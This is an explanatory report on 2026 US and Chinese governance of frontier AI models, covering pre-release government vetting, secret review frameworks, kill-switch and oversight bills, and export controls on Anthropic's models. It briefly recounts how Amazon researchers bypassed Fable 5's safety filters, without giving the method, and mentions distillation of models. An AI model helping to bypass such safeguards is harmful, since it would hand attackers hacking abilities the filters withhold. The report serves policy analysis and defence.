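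The threshold is secret, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes its definition of Critical. Under the order, the benchmark measures only hacking, so danger in another field, such as biology, would not alone put a model over the threshold. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

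The last part of section 3 says the section may not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep any powers other laws give them, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under the no-licensing clause alone.

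### The draft abandoned in May

At the start of his second term, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's.

By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them, which is close to what the June order says. *New AI Executive Order* (2026), a client alert by Cooper, Cease and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block, recounts that the administration withdrew an earlier version at the last moment, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the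 signing ceremony.

The withdrawn draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review each model, while OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for 14. The figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which compiled them from press reports that the White House did not confirm. Its summary also calls the 90-day review mandatory, which is even less certain. If the figures are right, the final 30-day period was much closer to what the companies wanted than to the draft. For developers that release a new model every few months, a 90-day review could have taken up most of the time between releases.

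### Which agencies are involved

Three departments lead the work under section 3, and several White House offices advise them. The table leaves out the president's science and technology adviser, whom the others also consult.

| Body | Main job | Role under section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign electronic intelligence and the security of military and intelligence systems | Helps lead the design of the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered models |
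| Treasury | Economic and financial policy | Helps lead the design |
| CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | Security of civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure | Helps lead the design; advises on designations |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Advises on the design and on designations |
| CAISI | Tests AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Not named; NIST advises on the design |

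CAISI's small formal role is surprising because the government previously tested frontier models through NIST. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST examine each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or require the results to be public. CAISI also tested Fable 5's filters in June. Yet the order leaves the Commerce Department off the list of bodies the NSA director consults before designating a model.

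The NSA is a sensible choice to make the decision because it knows from classified work how real attacks succeed and which systems are vulnerable. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the agency's ambitions for the programme. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

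Storing models and test results in federal systems gives spies and criminals another target. The order therefore subjects government access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats, but leaves the details to the framework.

### GPT-5.6 as the first test

Before the agencies had finished either the benchmark or the framework, a government request to OpenAI raised doubts about whether the review was really voluntary. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June and told the government beforehand about its plans and the model's abilities. Officials asked it to start with a limited preview instead. OpenAI agreed and released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it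 could. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes both statements.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that officials had to approve access case by case.

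On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public had waited 13 days, well within the 30 days set by the order.

It is unclear whether the government's request to OpenAI was really optional, because no developer is known to have refused one. The government is not known to have issued OpenAI any legal order, and the delay was short. But OpenAI had a product ready to launch and held it back, against its own wishes, until officials were satisfied. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's directive had taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

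Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained in any detail what officials tested during the 13-day delay or what had changed by 8 July, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made anyone safer. Officials were also more cautious than OpenAI's own framework required. GPT-5.6 was rated no higher than High, and the framework allows such models to go on general sale with the right safeguards.

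Other developers were cooperating too. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Meta was slower, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly urged the company in late June to submit its models. Public pressure is much weaker than a legal order, but it may be hard to ignore for a company that depends on the government's goodwill.

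GPT-6 Astra, which has a Critical rating, would be a more demanding case to review. OpenAI released it about a month after the framework was ready, so it is an obvious candidate for a full review. The government publishes neither its designations nor the names of participants, so the public depends on OpenAI to disclose any review.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time, but it did not release the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The next day, staff from those three companies met at the White House with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others to go through the framework. Yicai put the number of companies at more than ten.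 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the meeting who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. "National security risk" could also cover more than the hacking ability that the order's benchmark measures.

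During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. Employees' access is also limited. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees, which would be a significant restriction because companies use unreleased models for their own research and programming. Various officials take part in the review. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leads it jointly with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, according to 高.

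Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, rather than early versions. This makes the results more useful, since the version tested is close to the one customers will get. But the government also sees the model late. A review that starts shortly before launch would probably not have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

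The reported exemption for open models leaves another gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes the exemption to three people familiar with the policy. Axios' sources added that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. That part makes sense, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. For the same reason, a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

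Officials may have been reluctant to burden American open-model developers with a review that Chinese developers did not face. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A source told Axios that the arrangement works because companies want to be in the government's "good graces", an incentive Chinese developers do not have. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was already considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

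Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials told companies in August they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. It was also secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether the framework limits developers' freedom to share models with foreign governments. The text appears to have stayed unpublished into December.

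### The argument over secrecy

The administration has a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark. If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The order does not classify the framework, but it doesn't require publication either. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework's defenders cite national security and say that the document will change as the technology does.

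Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but he saw none for hiding "how the program works". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September the group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the text.

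Chilson's distinction seems right. Developers, customers and Congress could know how long a review lasts, who conducts it, how officials choose partners and what happens after a disagreement, without learning anything about the tests. The point about a changing document is even weaker, since governments often publish rules and revise them later. Some annexes might still need protection, such as those describing where the government stores the models.

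On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for documents on the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. It received none and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms and names of participants, the legal basis, and the criteria for granting or withholding access. It does not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

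Much of the complaint is about speed. Officials apply the framework to each new model, so documents released after the usual delays would describe decisions that nobody can still influence. Protect Democracy also contrasts the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Researchers working on that failure cannot tell whether the federal review tests for it. In a separate motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would make the agencies process its requests faster.

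The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if Protect Democracy wins, it may receive heavily redacted documents, because the law lets agencies withhold confidential business information, which the companies' agreements probably contain.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

A licence normally has several features, and the US arrangement has only some of them.

| Feature of a licence | The US arrangement in 2026 |
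|---|---|
| The law requires an application | No; section 3 is voluntary |
| Applicants can read the conditions | No; the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Officials can hold back a release | In practice, yes, with GPT-5.6 |
| Acting without approval brings a penalty | None in the order, but the government can use other powers, such as export controls |
| Applicants can appeal | The order provides no appeal |

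The Center for American Progress argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In its account, the June directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later showed that the threat had worked. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to the president acting alone, in secret and without a specific law from Congress.

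People with very different politics have reached a similar conclusion. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing system and said that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the arrangement was a "soft compliance" system, since a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

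The government can reply that it has kept its promise, since nobody has to submit a model, the order sets a 30-day limit, and officials cleared GPT-5.6 in less than half that time. A voluntary system can also start within weeks and change quickly, while a statute might take Congress years. The order presents this approach as a way to deploy the best and most secure technology quickly without "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service sees a possible security benefit in giving agencies time to find ways to abuse a model before its release. It also sees risks in a voluntary system, because a major developer could stay out or the criteria could turn out too narrow.

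The order's no-licensing clause limits what officials can do under section 3, but the Commerce Department used a different power for the June directive. This weakens the argument that the directive breached the order, which the Center for American Progress makes when it calls the directive a "stark contradiction". It also means the clause protects developers less than it seems to.

"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had to wait for permission, which is the main burden of a licence, but without the published conditions and right of appeal that normally come with one. This one case doesn't establish that every covered model now needs approval. Most of the later evidence is in documents the government has not released. If the reports are right, the arrangement does not cover developers of open models.

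### Favouritism and the advantage of large companies

Unpublished criteria make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress argues that outsiders would not know if an administration named the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and left out the Democratic National Committee, or if it delayed one model while approving another from a company in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened.

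The administration's conflict with Anthropic gives some basis for this worry. MeriTalk reported that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in a preliminary ruling that did not finally decide the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she found the measures seemed "designed to punish Anthropic" and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

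Less than three months later, the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, while OpenAI received only a request. Timing is a simpler explanation for this difference than hostility, although either is possible. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak, whereas OpenAI could still change its launch plans. The government has also worked with Anthropic since then, lifting the directive within three weeks, helping choose organisations to receive Mythos 5 and asking for the company's comments on the framework. The record so far gives reason to want outside checks on the review, but it doesn't show that officials have used the review against Anthropic.

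Large companies may benefit even if every official acts fairly. The three leading developers commented on the rules before anyone else saw them and can plan their launches around them. Semafor reported that uninvited companies may decide not to volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that US allies were also left uncertain. Protect Democracy's complaint raises a related problem for customers, who cannot find out whether a competitor or supplier has early access to a model, and for independent software developers, who have no visible way to become trusted partners.

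Makers of open models disagree about what their exemption will do. Avoiding a possible 30-day wait could help them catch up with the leading companies, but some told Nolan they feared customers would treat reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. A hospital or bank that must justify its choice of supplier might well do so, even though the review is not meant to certify a product. If the government published the framework, it could state plainly what a review does and does not establish.

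### Bills in Congress

Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask which standards it used to assess models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted Congress to set public rules in law. Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July would do part of that.

The first is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national framework based on risk. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks. They would also have to hire a licensed independent auditor and give it enough access to check whether the framework is adequate and whether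 the company follows it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the auditors would report to CAISI, which the bill would establish in law. Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

The bill would license auditors, who would assess a developer's procedures instead of approving each model. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising proposal so far because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so they can change as models improve. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, so the bill's success would depend heavily on how strictly CAISI supervised the auditors.

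*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company uses only internally. Such an order could have applied to the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier AI.

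The second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order them to do so if a system can cause catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. A shutdown order could not disable downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

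An older Senate bill is closer to a true licence. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and it would make the most powerful developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The leading companies want different things from Congress. Yicai reported that Anthropic supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block high-risk models, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the states' rules. Google favours an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee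 in early September. Neither that bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have become law.

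## How export controls have been applied to AI models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. The bills in Congress would give officials new powers to suspend a model, but the department achieved much the same result with a power it already had.

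### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

The June order covered exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An export means sending or taking a controlled item out of the US. A re-export moves the item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country.

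A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US. Even though nothing leaves the country, the regulations count the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, and the company may need a licence. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including companies incorporated outside the US.

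BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that often precede a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that public restrictions have often followed.

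The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using the second power to cover every foreign person in the world.

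### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. Within days, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides describe the next few days differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts may be true,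 since Anthropic could have refused because it thought the evidence was weak.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website, but this was impractical for a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company also had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

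The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 23 June, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

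### How the controls ended

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown took part in the negotiations with Lutnick, while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction. On 26 June, Lutnick sent the company another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. According to Bove, over 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

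The annex let Anthropic check organisations instead of users' nationalities. A listed bank could give the model to a French analyst in its security team without a licence. This suggests that officials cared more about which organisations had the model than about the nationality of their staff.

On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

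Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work with the government's testers.
- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide its threat reports before publication. It will also join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
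- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for tests.
- It will help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so some of the commitments continued existing practice. The company called them part of a collaboration, but it also has a strong reason to keep them because Lutnick can reimpose the controls. OpenAI and Google are not known to have faced the same condition, although both have given the government early access to models.

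The government kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 even after the formal restriction ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on access for its foreign partners.

### Whether the bypass justified the order

Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full hacking ability, and Amazon's researchers had bypassed one of them almost immediately. Officials could reasonably fear that somebody would soon find a wider bypass, even if the first one revealed little. Sacks went further and claimed that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

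Anthropic replied that the method gave attackers nothing they could not already get, since weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the results in its tests. The Kimi result matters most for an export control, because the US government cannot keep a foreign attacker from using a Chinese model.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. The company argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, nobody could release a frontier model. R Street Institute quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and called the government's response "an own goal".

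On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. It named the models it had tested, and the government has not published a technical reply. But the company was assessing a complaint about its own product, and its tests covered only what Amazon's method had obtained, so they could not show what a more determined attacker might have got from Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier before the model returned, which shows that there was something to fix, though fixing it may not have required a worldwide shutdown.

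CAISI's reported praise for the original filters is hard to reconcile with the order, since CAISI is part of the department that issued it. Officials may have acted before CAISI's researchers finished testing, or they may have had other concerns they did not disclose.

The bypass seems a weaker justification for restricting Mythos 5, because its users were selected partners who already had the model without a filter on hacking. Lutnick later wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. That could explain why he released Mythos 5 first, to a fixed list of US organisations, and kept the public model offline for longer.

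### Whether using a model is an export

If Anthropic sent a model's parameters abroad, it would fairly clearly be exporting technology. But most users only send prompts to a computer run by Anthropic or a cloud company and get answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of the model, because the user never sees its parameters, design or source code.

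Past advisory opinions support that view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the provider did not transfer technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Lawyers at Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power.

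The department could answer that people can copy a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is also possible, though the regulations still exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

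Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This theory would fit the government's concern about dangerous outputs. But the June letter covered the models as a whole, including their harmless answers about cooking or tax, and named no controlled items that the answers might help build.

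No court has decided the question. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore use the same legal theory again.

In November, BIS restricted a different kind of remote access by controlling chips rather than the use of an AI model. Its rule on advanced chips and servers took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply such chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

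The same rule formally removed the entry for AI model parameters from the control list. The Biden administration created that entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. To restrict another model, the Commerce Department will probably have to write a new rule or send another private letter.

### What checking nationality would require

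The order covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as users abroad, so Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses alone. It would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residency from each user, such as a passport or green card. A US driving licence usually doesn't show either status. The identity checks AI companies run for trusted access are also designed to establish who a user is, not whether export law counts that user as foreign.

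Business customers make the problem harder because one company account may serve thousands of employees, so Anthropic would have to rely on the company to know each person's status and keep foreign staff out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look beyond people who log in directly. A sales program or coding tool might send requests to the model in the background, and some tools switch to the newest model automatically. An AI agent might also call the model while working for a foreign contractor. In each case, Anthropic sees a request from the customer's software but not the nationality of whoever is using it.

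A check that wrongly cleared only 1 in 1,000 of a service's 10 million foreign users would still leave the company serving 10,000 people without a licence. Violations can bring civil and criminal penalties, so a cautious company would probably shut the service down until it had a better system, as Anthropic did.

### Speed, reach and accountability

The "is informed" letter is useful in an emergency. The department restricted both models three days after their release, while Congress could have taken months to pass a law. If Fable 5 had given the public a powerful new way to attack hospitals or banks, a delay for public comment could have done serious harm. The department also eased and ended the restrictions within three weeks.

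But the order was poorly matched to the risk. As written, it would have let an American criminal in Chicago keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Canadian defending a hospital in the same city. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argued that the order covered all foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, not because officials wanted to cut off Europe. That is plausible, especially since the shutdown also affected Americans.

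Foreign customers still had reason to worry, because Washington had cut off their access to a tool without warning and they had no part in the talks that restored it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders and helped Chinese competitors. Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

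The order threatened the ability of Anthropic's foreign employees to do their jobs. Rozenshtein pointed out that even a narrow control on the parameters could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A lasting rule of this kind would also make it harder for US developers to recruit abroad. The exemption of 26 June removed the immediate difficulty after two weeks, but foreign researchers now know that the government can suddenly bar them from their own work.

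The government also gave Anthropic no specific reasons in the letter and published none afterwards, so other developers could not tell which abilities or weaknesses might lead to a similar order. The lack of stated reasons made it harder to rule out a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. His comment does not show why Lutnick acted, but it would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published technical reasons.

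Anthropic could ask the department for a licence or negotiate with it, but no independent body is known to have examined the evidence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the fastest and "least answerable" tool the administration had. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

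Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a more modest improvement that would not need a new law. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a temporary control in a category it keeps for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, but they would still lack an independent appeal, and BIS would still have to decide whether using a model counts as an export.

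### China's draft controls

China has proposed controls that treat remote use the opposite way. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

China has proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. It would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities, according to the Ministry of Commerce's explanation, which 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Anthropic's filters draw a similar line between prohibited and dual-use work, but they apply to individual requests, while China's rules would apply to transfers of technology. The proposed bans also include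 models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a Chinese company installs a restricted model on a customer's computers in Brazil, it needs a licence. If it installs the model in its own cloud abroad, it can get one through a simplified procedure. If the Brazilian customer uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, the controls do not apply.

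| | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models from one company | 23 AI technologies |
| Foreign use through a website or programming interface | Licence required | Exempt |
| Installing the model abroad | Licence required | Licence required for restricted technology |
| Foreign nationals inside the country | Covered | Apparently not, since the test is whether technology leaves China |
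| Public comment | None | 16 October to 15 November |
| Position in early December 2026 | Lifted on 30 June | Still a draft, with a temporary duty to register exports |

China's approach is easier to apply because a company knows when it is transferring a model but may not know the nationality of everyone who uses it. It also protects sales. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggested that developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while the government gains more control over sensitive transfers.

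The exemption does less to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims. A foreign attacker could still send requests to a restricted Chinese model, and only the developer's own filters and monitoring could stop them. Open-source releases leave a larger gap. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promises almost immediate approval for new open-source exports. If that applies to a restricted model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, the model could be released for anyone to download after little more than a filing. China may tighten access in other ways, since AsiaOne also cited a Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign use of the most advanced models.

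The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Until they do, Chinese companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. This also applies to deals already under way on 16 October.

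## How governments and industry coordinate the finding and fixing of software flaws

Export controls, filters and identity checks give defenders time to find software flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, told the software's maintainers, written a patch and installed it on the affected machines. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the later steps. In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help with those steps.

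### Where the queue forms

By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 this year. That number includes only detected attacks, and attackers may yet exploit some of the newest flaws.

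A rich company can keep up with finding and fixing the flaws in its own software. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Administrators at Microsoft's customers then had to test and install the updates.

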